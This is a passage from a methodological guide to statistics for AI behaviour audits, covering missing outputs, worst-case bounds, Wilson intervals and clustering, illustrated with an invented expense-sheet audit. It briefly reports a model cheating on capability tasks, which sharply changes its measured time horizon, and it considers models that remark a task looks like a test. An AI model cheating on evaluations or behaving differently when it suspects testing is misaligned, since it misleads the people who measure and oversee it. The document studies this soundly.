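The rate over valid outputs rises by two thirds, although the model approves no more sheets than before. Dropping the refusals leaves mostly subtle errors in one condition and an even mix in the other. Similarly, a treatment in a clinical trial can cause people to drop out of one group. Statisticians call this selection on a consequence of the treatment. Clinical researchers guard against it by analysing all participants in their originally assigned groups, including those who stopped taking the drug.

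The bias can also go the other way. If the 160 refusals had fallen on the subtle sheets, only 8 approvals would remain among 240 valid outputs (3.3%), and the cue would seem to make the model more careful. The rate over requested completions would also fall, to 2.0%. That rate would correctly show that fewer users receive a false approval, but it would not be evidence that the model had become better at finding errors.

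The full denominator keeps the two conditions comparable, but readers can't use it to distinguish a change in the model's judgment from a change in its willingness to answer. They also need the refusal rates, which were 12% with the cue and 2% without it in the original invented audit.

### Worst-case bounds

An auditor can calculate how much the unscored outputs could matter without guessing what they would have shown. Suppose an audit requested *N* completions, of which *x* show the target behaviour and another *u* have unknown results. The rate is *x*/*N* if none of the unknown outputs would have shown the behaviour, and (*x* + *u*)/*N* if all of them would have. The rate with every completion scored must lie between these worst-case bounds, whatever the reason for the missing scores.

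The range is *u*/*N* wide, the share of unknown outputs. If the auditor treats refusals as unknown, the invented audit has 80 unknown outputs with the cue and 20 without. If the auditor instead counts a refusal as absence of the behaviour, only the malformed and missing outputs are unknown, 32 with the cue and 12 without.

| Invented audit: worst-case bounds | With the cue | Without the cue | Difference |
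|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Refusals unknown | 12.0% to 32.0% | 4.75% to 9.75% | 2.25 to 27.25 points |
| Refusal counts as absence | 12.0% to 20.0% | 4.75% to 7.75% | 4.25 to 15.25 points |

The smallest possible difference is the lowest rate with the cue minus the highest rate without it (12.0 − 9.75 = 2.25). The largest is the highest rate with the cue minus the lowest rate without it (32.0 − 4.75 = 27.25). The uncertainties of the two conditions therefore add, so 20 points with the cue and 5 points without it give a range of 25 points.

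Both ranges for the difference lie above zero, so the model approved the faulty sheets more often with the cue in this set of 800 completions, whatever the unscored outputs would have contained. The size of the effect is still uncertain, and a difference of 2 points would call for a very different response than one of 27 points. The bounds also leave out sampling error, the chance variation between sets of completions, which widens the ranges further.

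The ends of such a range are usually implausible, and an auditor can show how implausible by working out what the unscored outputs would have to contain. The difference would be 2.25 points only if all 20 unscored outputs without the cue were approvals and none of the 80 with the cue were. It would fall below 5 points only if the 20 contained at least ten more approvals than the 80. Few readers would find this likely, because only 5% of the valid outputs without the cue were approvals. Clinical statisticians call such a calculation a tipping-point analysis.

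An explicit assumption can also narrow the range. Suppose that unscored outputs show the behaviour at least half as often and at most twice as often as valid ones in the same condition. If refusals are treated as unknown, the rate is then between 13.5% and 18.0% with the cue and between about 4.9% and 5.25% without it, a difference of about 8 to 13 points. This range is far more useful but only as reliable as the assumption, so an auditor who reports it should give the worst-case bounds next to it.

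### What a refusal counts as

How an audit should count refusals depends on whose experience it describes. If it measures how often the endpoint tells a user that a faulty sheet is correct, a refusal counts as absence of the behaviour, because the user has not received a false approval. The appropriate range is then 12.0% to 20.0%.

If the question is how the checkpoint judges sheets when it does judge them, refusals count as unknown outcomes, and the appropriate range is 12.0% to 32.0%. This applies when the auditor suspects that a provider's filter causes the refusals and that another company could offer the same model without the filter. It also applies when users can easily get around a refusal by rephrasing, because the model's behaviour after the rephrasing is what matters and the refused outputs contain no information about it.

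Some audits measure refusal itself. An auditor testing whether a model denies help to certain people should count refusals as positive results. In the study by Kashif and colleagues, for example, Llama refused 58 of 60 prompts about North Koreans, which could be the most important finding about how the model treats that group.

The auditor should record the choice among these treatments in the plan, along with the sorting rules, before seeing any counts. If the first two questions both matter, as they often will, the auditor can report both ranges.

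### Unequal losses in two audits

Real audits also leave more outputs unscored in some conditions than in others, even when the overall share is small. Lo (2026, *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum*) asked three models to recommend New York apartments to 150 fictional renters. Each prompt listed 120 real apartments and asked for five. The requests came in four versions: a neutral one, two with names that suggested different racial identities, and one in which the renter mentioned a housing voucher.

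In an audit meant to measure the effect of an identity cue, 209 of 6,840 calls (3.1%) failed to return a readable answer. Many auditors would have dropped these calls without comment. For one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, the failure rate was related to the cue. It was 4.74% in the neutral version and 2.37% with one set of names. A difference this large across the four versions would arise by chance less than 1% of the time (p = 0.007).

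Lo therefore calculated worst-case ranges for the identity comparisons. One outcome was the *rent gap*, the difference between the typical rent of the recommended apartments and that of a benchmark set of suitable apartments. Mentioning a voucher changed the gap by −$24 a month among the answers received, but the worst-case range was −$126 to +$101. All the worst-case ranges included zero.

Lo takes this as support for the finding that identity made almost no detectable difference, and points out that the ranges are narrow compared with the roughly $700 by which the models overshot when renters put price first. Because the ranges include zero, the results are consistent with no disparity once the missing answers are accounted for, but they don't show that there was none. The ranges also allow for a disparity of more than $100 a month, which would matter to a tenant. The comparison with $700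 doesn't help, because that figure measures how well the models optimise and has nothing to do with identity.

To compute a worst case for an outcome in dollars, such as rent, the auditor has to choose extreme values to stand in for missing answers. The record should state those values. Rates don't require this choice because they can't go below 0% or above 100%. The worst-case bounds should also apply to the same estimate as the main result. In Lo's paper, the effect of one set of names on the rent gap is +$5.32 in the main results, but the estimate reported alongside the worst-case range is −$3.30.

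The losses were larger in *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026), a study of language models as judges. Twelve models gave yes-or-no verdicts on computer code, online comments and meals, either in a fresh conversation (the baseline) or after a series of earlier verdicts with a set mix of "yes" and "no". The parser could not extract a verdict from 5,965 of the 84,088 replies (7.09%). This share was 9.71% at baseline and between 6.29% and 7.38% in the other conditions, so every comparison with the baseline involved unequal losses.

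Temkit measured the effect of the earlier verdicts as Cohen's *d*, here the average shift divided by the standard deviation of the individual shifts. The readable replies gave *d* = −0.17, a change of about five percentage points in how often a model said "no". Filling in the unreadable replies in the two most extreme ways gave −0.025 and −0.32. The effect stayed negative in both cases, but its size ranged from almost zero to nearly twice the original estimate. The paper calls −0.17 the "optimistic end" of this range, although it lies near the middle. For comparison, an earlier repair of the parser had moved the estimate only from −0.14 to −0.17.

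The losses behind the pooled 7.09% were also uneven across models. Qwen3 30B and Claude Opus 4.6 produced about two thirds of the unreadable replies, while DeepSeek V4 Flash produced 4 in 8,190. The first two often hedged with phrases such as "This depends on", which the parser could not turn into a yes or no. Temkit also found that earlier verdicts had about twice as much influence on items a model was already unsure about. Hedged replies probably come from those items. If so, the analysis excluded the outputs most likely to show the effect, and the data would be missing not at random. Leaving out Opus altogether did not change the overall estimate, but this shows only that the result does not depend on Opus.

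### Counting every gap as a failure

Many tests of ability, such as the JMed48k benchmark, avoid the problem by counting every non-answer as wrong. This simple rule keeps the denominator fixed and removes any advantage a model could gain by answering only the easy questions. As with truncated outputs, it suits an audit of whether a user gets a correct answer.

The rule favours the model when the audit measures bad behaviour. Counting gaps as wrong makes a model look worse in a test of ability, but counting them as absence of the behaviour in the invented audit lowers the rate from 15.0% to 12.0%. A provider whose servers failed more often would then get a better result. Counting all gaps as approvals would instead give 32.0%, but the model approved nothing in most of the outputs counted as approvals.

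In a comparison, even a rule that sounds strict can miss the worst case. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tested whether language models act on what they know about their own weaknesses. Its main measure, the confident failure rate, was how often a model went ahead by itself in a subject where it was weak and got the answer wrong. In one condition the model decided whether to go ahead, and in another an external program decided, using the model's earlier scores.

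About 28% of the task components in this part of the study had no result because calls to the provider failed. Wang analysed the data in several ways.

| Treatment of missing results in *MIRROR* | Model decides | Program decides | Mean reduction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Leave them out | 64.5% | 18.9% | 72.9% |
| Count them as incorrect | 70.6% | 34.9% | 55.5% |
| Weight the available results | 64.6% | 18.9% | 72.9% |
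| Allow for a moderate dependence on the unseen result | – | – | 12.3% to 77.8% |

Counting missing results as incorrect nearly doubled the lower failure rate but barely changed the higher one, because added failures make a bigger difference when failures are rare. This reduced the estimated benefit of the external program.

This treatment, which Wang calls conservative, gives a smaller benefit than leaving the gaps out, but it fills the gaps in both conditions in the same direction. The least favourable case for the program would count its missing results as failures and the unaided model's as successes. The last row of the table goes part of the way towards that case, and the reduction could then be as small as 12.3%. The same problem appears in the invented audit. With refusals treated as unknown, counting all gaps as approvals in both conditions gives a difference of 22.25 points, and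 counting none gives 7.25. The worst case, which fills the gaps in opposite directions, gives 2.25.

The percentages in *MIRROR* also show why a record has to include the averaging method. The paper's main text gives reductions of 73.5% and 55.9% for the first two treatments, which differ slightly from the detailed table in its appendix. Calculating the reductions directly from the mean rates in that table gives 70.7% and 50.6%. Part of the discrepancy may arise because averaging each model's reduction can give a different result from comparing the average rates. The direction of the finding is the same either way, but a reader checking the headline figure would not know which number to expect.

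### Weighting and filling in

Weighting is meant to compensate for the outputs that a condition removed by giving more weight to similar outputs that remain. In the variation with obvious and subtle errors, the cue left 40 of 200 outputs valid for the obvious sheets, so each counts five times. All 200 outputs for the subtle sheets are valid, so each counts once. The weighted rate is 40/(40 × 5 + 200) = 10%, the same as without the cue, so the false effect disappears.

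This method is called inverse-probability weighting because each weight is one divided by the chance that an output of its kind is valid. It works if the auditor has recorded whatever determines which outputs are lost, here the type of error. It fails if, among the subtle sheets, the model refuses exactly when it would otherwise have approved. The remaining outputs would then differ from the ones they replace, and giving them more weight would not help.

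For this reason, the agreement between the first and third rows of the *MIRROR* table is weak reassurance. Wang's tests showed that results were not missing completely at random; the losses were related to features such as the model, the subject and the difficulty of the task. Weighting corrects for these features, and it changed almost nothing, which suggests that they did not distort the comparison much. But weighting, like leaving out the gaps, assumes that the missing results don't differ from the available ones in some unrecorded way. The wide range in the last row shows how much the comparison depends on this assumption.

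Weighting also needs enough valid outputs of every kind. In the study by Kashif and colleagues, Llama's 58 refusals left only two answers about North Koreans, so each would have to stand for 30 outputs. A single unusual answer would determine half of the estimate. If a prompt produces no valid output, weighting cannot replace the missing data.

Another approach is to fill each gap with a plausible answer. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models a choice between two defensible courses of action in each of 224 scenarios, to measure which cultural values the models favoured. Their main analysis excludes refusals and unreadable outputs, which made up 1.79% to 2.53% of outputs, depending on the language and sampling settings. An alternative analysis fills each gap with the most common response to the same item. They combined this choice with others, such as whether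 to leave out scenarios with fewer than five usable answers, to produce 48 versions of the analysis.

Specifying many versions is good practice, because readers can see whether a conclusion depends on one arbitrary choice. But filling gaps with the most common response has a drawback for audits of rare behaviours. In the invented audit, the most common answer to nearly every prompt will be "incorrect", unless the approvals are concentrated on a few sheets. The method would then turn almost all the gaps into rejections and lower the rate with the cue from 15.0% to about 12%, which is close to counting gaps as absence of the behaviour. Later calculations would also include the filled-in answers as if they were real data, making the result appear more certain than it is.

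The problem is worse when gaps cluster on particular items. In the English version of the test, Didenko and colleagues had no usable answer for 38 combinations of model and scenario, spread over four models. At 30 runs each, these account for 1,140 of the 2,658 unusable outputs, or 43%. The model has no typical answer to fill in for those scenarios, and using other models' answers would assume that it responds as they do, when the test is supposed to measure how models differ. The overall loss was only 1.79%, but three of the models lost 11 scenarios each, about 5% of the test.

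### Exclusions that depend on judgment

An auditor can also exclude outputs that arrived intact, usually because they don't seem to measure what the test was meant to measure. For example, the model may have exploited a flaw in the task. Such exclusions can affect a result far more than lost connections do.

In June 2026, METR, an organisation that measures the capabilities of AI systems, published a post estimating the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the same model and tasks, the estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the runs in which the model cheated.

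Counting a cheating run as a failure generally lowers an estimate of the model's ability, and counting it as a success raises it. Leaving it out assumes that an honest attempt would have gone about as well as the model's other attempts. None of these choices is obviously right, because the model might have been able to do the task properly, or it might have cheated because it could not. The auditor knows what the model did, which is not true of a refused or missing output, but as with those outputs, the result depends on how the auditor counts the run.

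An audit that removes outputs for such reasons therefore needs to report how many it removed in each condition, and the rate under each reasonable treatment. In the invented audit, an auditor might want to exclude valid outputs in which the model remarks that the sheet looks like a test. If there were 40 of these with the cue, none of them approvals, excluding them would raise the rate over valid outputs from 15.0% to 17.1% (48/280). Readers could not notice this unless the record also gave the count of valid outputs before the exclusion.

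### Choosing the main figure

Auditors most commonly leave out unscored outputs, but this is often the least defensible approach in a comparison. It is reasonable if the unscored outputs are few, similarly frequent across conditions and plausibly unrelated to the results, or if the audit is meant to cover only the answers that the model gives. A low overall share of unscored outputs is not enough, as the 3.1% in Lo's audit shows, so the auditor has to compare the shares by condition first.

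For comparisons between conditions, the rate over requested completions is usually the better main figure, because the auditor fixes its denominator before the model responds. However, it counts every missing or unscorable output as absence of the behaviour. The auditor should say so, and also report the rate over valid outputs and the refusal rates. Weighting is a useful supplement if the losses depend on recorded features of the prompts and every type of prompt still has a fair number of valid outputs.

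Worst-case bounds require the fewest assumptions, and the auditor can calculate them from counts already in the record. They are sometimes too wide to be informative, as with Sonnet's agreement with itself in *JudgeSense*, but whether a bound is too wide depends on the size of the effect.

Another part of Lo's study shows that bounds can settle a question even when many results are missing. GPT-5.6 Luna had to pick the cheapest apartments from lists of different lengths. Its five recommendations included the cheapest one in 93.7% of 174 readable replies when the list had 10 apartments, but in only 53.5% of 170 when it had 80. The study planned 200 completions at each length, so 13% of results were missing for the short list and 15% for the long one. Worst-case bounds over all 200 are 81.5% to 94.5% for the short list and 45.5% to 60.5% for the long one. The success rate therefore fell by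 at least 21 points, whatever the missing results would have been.

If the bounds are too wide to answer the question, it is better to lose fewer outputs than to use more elaborate statistics, which will only replace missing information with assumptions. Lo recommends having the provider's software enforce the answer format, which would remove most malformed outputs but not refusals. In the invented audit, if refusals count as absence of the behaviour, eliminating the malformed outputs (24 with the cue and 8 without) would narrow the range for the difference from 11 points to 3. If refusals are treated as unknown, the range would still be 17 points wide, and only changing the prompts or the endpoint could narrow it much further.

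## Uncertainty intervals for rates and for differences between conditions

Worst-case bounds account for outputs that nobody could score, but they treat the scored ones as fixed. If the auditor in the invented audit sent the same 800 requests again, the model might approve 43 or 55 faulty sheets with the cue instead of 48. The 15.0% rate therefore needs an interval that shows how far chance could have moved it.

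If many auditors ran the same audit independently and each calculated a 95% confidence interval, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate. Statisticians call this share *coverage*. Many people misread it as the probability that the true rate lies inside one particular interval. Stating that probability requires a Bayesian interval, which starts from an assumption about how likely each rate was before the audit.

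### The same prompts or new ones

"The true rate" can mean the rate the model would show if the auditor sent the same 100 expense sheets over and over, or the rate over all sheets of this kind, of which the 100 are a sample. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), report AI 800-3 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the two quantities separate names. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on a fixed set of questions, and *generalized accuracy* is performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set. Audits of behaviour need the same distinction.

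An interval for fixed prompts covers only the randomness in the model's answers. An interval for new prompts is wider because it also covers the randomness in which prompts the auditor wrote. NIST's summary, *New Report*, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

An interval that treats the prompts as fixed is appropriate when an auditor reruns one test to see whether an endpoint has changed. But a finding such as "the model approves faulty accounts more readily when an accountant has approved them" is about accounts in general, so it needs the wider interval. Because the auditor wrote the 100 expense sheets instead of sampling them at random from real ones, even the wider interval applies only to further sheets produced in the same way. The sheets that real users submit may be quite different.

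### An interval for one rate

The usual starting point is Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, which urged evaluators to publish a standard error and the number of questions with every score. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one. For a rate *p* from *n* independent outputs, it is

√( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

and the 95% interval is *p* ± 1.96 standard errors. For 48 approvals in 320 valid outputs, the standard error is 2.0 points and the interval runs from 11.1% to 18.9%. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, according to which the average of many independent results follows a bell curve, whatever the individual results look like.

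The normal-approximation formula fails when there are few outputs or the behaviour is rare, because the distribution of the observed rate is then lopsided. The formula also estimates the standard error from the observed rate itself. If 1 of 20 outputs shows the behaviour, the 95% interval starts at −4.6%, which is impossible. If none does, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, which wrongly implies that 20 outputs are enough to prove the behaviour never occurs.

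In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) used simulation to test how often intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT) contain the true rate. They drew 100 true rates evenly from between 0 and 1 and generated 200 data sets for each rate at each of four sizes, from 3 to 100 results. With 100 results, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer they did worse. These figures are averages over all true rates, and coverage is lower for rates near 0 and 1, which affects audits because many audited behaviours are rare.

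Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the *Wilson interval*. Wilson's method goes through every possible true rate and keeps those that lie within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from the candidate rate instead of the observed one. The result, with *z* = 1.96, is

[ *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

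The *Clopper–Pearson interval* uses the probabilities of the counts directly. Its lower end is the true rate at which a count at or above the observed one would have a 2.5% probability. Its upper end is the true rate at which a count at or below the observed one would have that probability.

| Outputs with the behaviour | Normal approximation | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 48 of 320 (invented audit, with the cue) | 11.1% to 18.9% | 11.5% to 19.3% | 11.3% to 19.4% |
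| 19 of 380 (invented audit, without the cue) | 2.8% to 7.2% | 3.2% to 7.7% | 3.0% to 7.7% |
| 1 of 20 | −4.6% to 14.6% | 0.9% to 23.6% | 0.1% to 24.9% |
| 0 of 20 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 16.1% | 0% to 16.8% |

Clopper–Pearson guarantees at least 95% coverage for independent outputs, but its intervals are usually wider than necessary. Wilson's coverage is close to 95% on average but can fall slightly below that. Wilson is a sensible default, and Clopper–Pearson suits an auditor who must be able to defend a guarantee of at least 95% coverage. A Bayesian interval that treats all rates as equally likely beforehand gives about 11.5% to 19.3% for the condition with the cue, the same as the Wilson interval.

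Miller and Bowyer et al. disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Miller's formula assumes a large number of questions, and Bowyer et al. accept it when there are thousands. For the 320 outputs here, the choice of formula moves the interval by less than half a point. All of these formulas also assume that the outputs are independent, and that assumption matters much more in this audit than the choice of formula.

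### When no output shows the behaviour

Safety audits often find nothing, and the record should then say how common the behaviour could still be. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no event in *n* independent outputs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the upper bound

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If none of *n* outputs shows the behaviour, the 95% upper bound on its rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), because any higher rate would have produced at least one event more than 95% of the time. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 320 outputs, the exact bound is 0.93% and the rule gives 0.94%. For small samples the rule is too high (15% instead of 13.9% for 20 outputs, and 50% instead of 39% for six). With a bound of 0.93%, an endpoint that handles a million such requests a day could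 still produce the behaviour about 9,300 times daily.

This one-sided bound puts the whole 5% risk of error at one end. The two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval splits the risk between its ends, so its upper end for zero events is 1 − 0.025^(1/*n*), or about 3.7/*n*. Writers mix the two up. In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, a study of AI code reviewers, Kwon (2026) found no false claims among 178 and gives a "rule-of-three" value of about 2.1%, which matches the two-sided formula. The rule of three gives 3/178, or 1.7%. Kwon does not use the figure as an upper bound, because the 178 claims are not independent. Giving the formula next to the number in a record avoids the confusion.

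### Four completions of one prompt

Suppose one sheet in the invented audit has its error in a currency conversion, and the model nearly always misses it. The model's four completions for that sheet will probably all be approvals, but they are evidence about only one sheet. Miller warns against pooling repeated answers to the same question as if they were separate draws.

The *intraclass correlation*, written ρ, measures how much outputs from the same prompt resemble each other, as the share of the total variation in results that comes from differences between prompts. If ρ is 0, the prompt makes no difference and every completion adds independent information. If ρ is 1, all four completions for a sheet get the same verdict, so three of them are redundant. At ρ = 0.5 and an overall approval rate of 15%, a model that has approved a sheet once has a 57.5% chance of approving it in another completion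 (0.15 + 0.5 × 0.85).

Survey statisticians have long corrected for such clustering with the *design effect*, the factor by which it inflates the variance of a rate:

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of outputs per prompt. With the cue, the invented audit has 320 valid outputs from 100 prompts, or 3.2 per prompt. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 2.2 × 0.5 = 2.1, so the 320 outputs are equivalent to 320/2.1 ≈ 152 independent ones. Using 152 as *n* in Wilson's formula widens the interval from 11.5–19.3% to 10.2–21.5%. Without the cue, there are 3.8 valid outputs per prompt and the design effect is 2.4, so the 380 outputs are equivalent to about 158 independent ones. The interval widens from 3.2–7.7% to 2.5–9.6%.

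| Assumed ρ (invented audit, with the cue) | Design effect | Equivalent independent outputs | Wilson interval |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.00 | 320 | 11.5% to 19.3% |
| 0.25 | 1.55 | 206 | 10.8% to 20.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.10 | 152 | 10.2% to 21.5% |
| 1 | 3.20 | 100 | 9.3% to 23.3% |

The average of 3.2 valid outputs per prompt doesn't show how those outputs are distributed across prompts. If the 80 unscored outputs all came from the same 20 prompts, the other 80 prompts would have four valid outputs each. The design effect would then be 2.5, and the 320 valid outputs would be equivalent to only 128 independent outputs. Readers can check this if the record gives the number of valid outputs for each prompt.

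These corrected intervals apply to new prompts. If the audit were repeated on the same 100 prompts, differences between prompts would add no uncertainty. Only the variance within prompts would remain, which is half of the total if ρ is 0.5, and the interval would shrink to roughly 12.2–17.8%. The uncorrected interval of 11.5–19.3% is therefore too narrow for new prompts and too wide for the original 100.

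An auditor can also use the design effect to decide how to divide a fixed number of requests between prompts and repeated completions. With ρ = 0.5 and no losses, 100 prompts with four completions each are equivalent to 160 independent outputs. Ten completions per prompt would take two and a half times as many requests but raise that figure only to 182, and no number of completions can raise it above 200. Sending 400 different prompts once each would give the equivalent of 400 independent outputs. But an auditor who sends each prompt only once can't estimate ρ or say how consistently the model treats a given sheet, so two or three completions per prompt are often a reasonable compromise.

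Some auditors try to remove the randomness by lowering the *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Miller advises against this unless low temperature is the object of study. Lowering the temperature changes the model's behaviour and may only move the variation from within prompts to between them. In Miller's example of a true-or-false test, the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature zero, the model's answer to each question is either always right or always wrong, which triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4.

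### How large the correlation is in practice

The ρ of 0.5 in the invented audit is an assumption, and real values vary widely. Miller compared standard errors with and without a correction for clustering on three tests, using results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the corrected standard error was about three times the uncorrected one. It was 1.9 times as large on a maths test that repeats each question in ten languages, and 1.1 times as large on RACE-H, another reading test. Under the design effect formula, these ratios correspond to ρ values of roughly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1.

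Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked the correction against results whose true spread was known. A small maths model answered every problem in a large pool from GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems in which many problems share a template and differ only in names and numbers. Qiu then repeatedly drew 100 problems, sometimes from 100 templates and sometimes from fewer, and measured how often an interval calculated from the 100 contained the model's score on the whole pool.

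| 100 problems drawn from | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage of ordinary 95% intervals | Coverage when resampling templates |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 templates | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 templates | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 templates | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 templates | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary intervals stayed about 13.5 points wide, although the score became more than three times as variable. With ten templates, a 95% interval contained the true value about half the time. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 from a separate pilot and multiplied the width of the intervals by the square root of the design effect, a factor of 2.8 for ten problems per template. On data not used in the pilot, this restored coverage to between 93% and 98% for the concentrated draws.

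The repair did not work well when the score was whether at least one of 16 attempts succeeded, with coverage of only 76% for ten templates. Qiu also found a very different ρ, about 0.04, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks grouped by source project. Since ρ varied among the 129 systems tested as well, an auditor can't simply reuse a value measured on another model or test.

Auditors should look for every level at which prompts resemble each other. If the 100 expense sheets in the invented audit had come from ten templates, the template would be the proper cluster. Each template would account for about 32 valid outputs with the cue, and even a ρ of 0.1 between outputs from the same template would give a design effect of 4.1.

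An auditor can also estimate the variation at each level with a statistical model. Keller and colleagues used generalized linear mixed models, which treat each question's difficulty as a draw from a distribution and estimate that distribution together with the language model's ability. They applied the method to 22 language models on three common tests. According to NIST, it gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to simple averages, with narrower intervals, but required additional assumptions about the data.

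The method also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. In one comparison, models scored roughly 83% on both a task with small data tables and a task about logical validity. On the table task, their answers to the same question were more consistent, but their results varied more from one question to the next. An evaluator would therefore have learned less from repeating a table question than from repeating a logic question. In an audit like the invented one, with 67 approvals spread over two conditions, the method would have little data to use, and its extra precision would depend largely on its assumptions.

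If no output shows the behaviour, the data contain no information about ρ, so a cautious auditor can count each prompt as a single observation. With no approvals on 100 prompts, the upper bound would be 3.0%, compared with 0.93% for 320 independent outputs.

### The difference between two conditions

The invented audit asks whether the cue changes the approval rate, so its most important interval is the one for the difference of 10 points. Readers often mistakenly conclude that there is no difference when the separate intervals for two rates overlap. Over requested completions and with ρ = 0.5, the rate is 12.0% with the cue (interval 7.8–17.9%) and 4.75% without it (2.4–9.2%). These intervals overlap, but within them the two rates can be equal only if the first estimate is too high and the second is too low. The interval for the difference, calculated as below, runs from 1.1 to 13.6 points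 and excludes zero.

The statistician Robert Newcombe published a method in 1998 that builds the interval for a difference from two Wilson intervals. If the rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their Wilson intervals run from *l*₁ to *u*₁ and from *l*₂ to *u*₂, the limits are

lower: (*p*₁ − *p*₂) − √( (*p*₁ − *l*₁)² + (*u*₂ − *p*₂)² )

upper: (*p*₁ − *p*₂) + √( (*u*₁ − *p*₁)² + (*p*₂ − *l*₂)² )

For the rates over valid outputs, the uncorrected Wilson intervals give an interval of 5.6 to 14.7 points for the difference, and the intervals corrected for clustering give 3.4 to 17.0. Bowyer and colleagues call Newcombe's method better than the normal approximation but note that standard software libraries don't include it. The formula is short enough for an auditor to calculate in a spreadsheet.

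Newcombe's formula in this form treats the two conditions as unrelated, although the invented audit used the same 100 sheets in both. A sheet with a well-hidden error will tend to get more approvals with or without the cue, and comparing each sheet with itself removes that shared difficulty. Miller recommends such paired comparisons wherever two sets of results come from the same questions. If *r* is the correlation between the sheets' approval rates in the two conditions, the standard error of the difference is

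√( SE₁² + SE₂² − 2*r* · SE₁ · SE₂ )

With the correction for clustering, the two standard errors in the invented audit are 2.9 and 1.7 points. If *r* were 0, the interval from the normal approximation would run from 3.4 to 16.6 points, close to Newcombe's. If *r* were 0.5, it would run from 5.1 to 14.9. Pairing therefore recovers much of the precision lost to clustering, without additional requests. A negative correlation would widen the interval, but one is unlikely when the prompts differ by only one sentence.

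Readers cannot calculate *r* from the counts published for the invented audit, because they need the results for each prompt in both conditions. Unscored outputs can also leave a sheet unpaired. If the model always refused a sheet with the cue, that sheet has no approval rate over valid outputs in that condition. When the rate is calculated over requested completions, every sheet has a rate in both conditions.

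A *prompt-level bootstrap* accounts for both clustering and pairing without needing a formula for either. The auditor randomly draws 100 prompts from the original 100, with replacement, and keeps all eight completions for each drawn prompt, four with the cue and four without. The auditor then calculates the difference between the rates, repeats the procedure several thousand times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences. Drawing whole prompts is essential because drawing single completions would repeat the error of counting them as independent.

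Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals were too narrow for small data sets, and the last column of Qiu's results shows the same for a small number of clusters. Resampling templates gave 97% coverage with 50 templates but only 85% with ten. On SWE-bench, coverage was 53% for 40 tasks from two projects and 0% for 40 tasks from one project, because there was nothing to resample. Bootstrapping is reasonable with 100 prompts, but an auditor with only ten needs either more prompts or an estimate of ρ from elsewhere.

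Auditors must also choose what to resample. *DeflectBench* (Kanke, 2026) tests whether models will produce misleading arguments on request. It combined 80 claims with 15 prompt templates and requested five outputs per combination from each of four models, for 24,000 outputs in all. Its intervals come from resampling the 80 claims, which is far better than treating the outputs as independent. But the average refusal rate varied by only 11 points from claim to claim, whereas rewording the request could change one model's refusal rate by nearly 100 points. The intervals therefore account for how results might vary with new claims and the same 15 templates, but not for the choice of templates, which mattered much more.

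### A significant result that disappeared

Kwon's study is an example of correcting for clustering after finding an effect. Kwon tested whether AI reviewers find more defects in code if they get a second look at it. Kwon planted defects in eight code files and ran each version of the review system three times on each file, for 24 results per version. One version with a second look found the planted defect in 22 of 24 runs, compared with 14 of 24 for the version with a single look. A Fisher test, a standard test for such counts, gave *p* = 0.017, meaning that a difference this large would be rare if the versions were equally good. Another version found the defect in 18 of 24 runs, compared with 9 of 24 for a competing tool (*p* = 0.019), although seven of that tool's runs produced no output.

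The Fisher test assumes 24 independent results, but the runs on one file mostly agreed with each other. In 21 of the 32 combinations of file and version, all three runs succeeded or all three failed. Kwon therefore repeated the analysis with the file as the unit. In the comparison of 22 with 14, the two versions tied on three files, and the version with the second look did better on the other five. If the versions were equally good, each of those five differences would be equally likely to favour either version, giving 2⁵ = 32 equally likely patterns. Only two of these, the ones in which all five differences favour the same version, are as extreme as the observed result, so the corrected *p*-value is 2/32 = 0.0625. For the competing tool, it is 0.109. Both are above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

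More runs of the same eight files would hardly have helped, because this test can't produce a *p*-value below 0.0625 as long as the versions differ on only five files. Kwon calculates that the design had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the better version won on about 80% of the files, and that a follow-up would need 12 to 25 files. The study therefore concludes that eight files could not reveal an effect, not that there is none.

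The study is small, and Kwon wrote the test files and changed the analysis after seeing the data. But the per-file results are in the paper, so anyone can redo the calculation. The runs also varied in a way that no interval from a single session would capture. Three versions began with identical stored prompts, yet after that first step they had found the defect in 14, 15 and 20 of 24 runs. Kwon did not record whether the model version or settings had changed between sessions. An auditor can guard against such changes by sending the requests for both conditions in random order during the same period.

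### Many conditions

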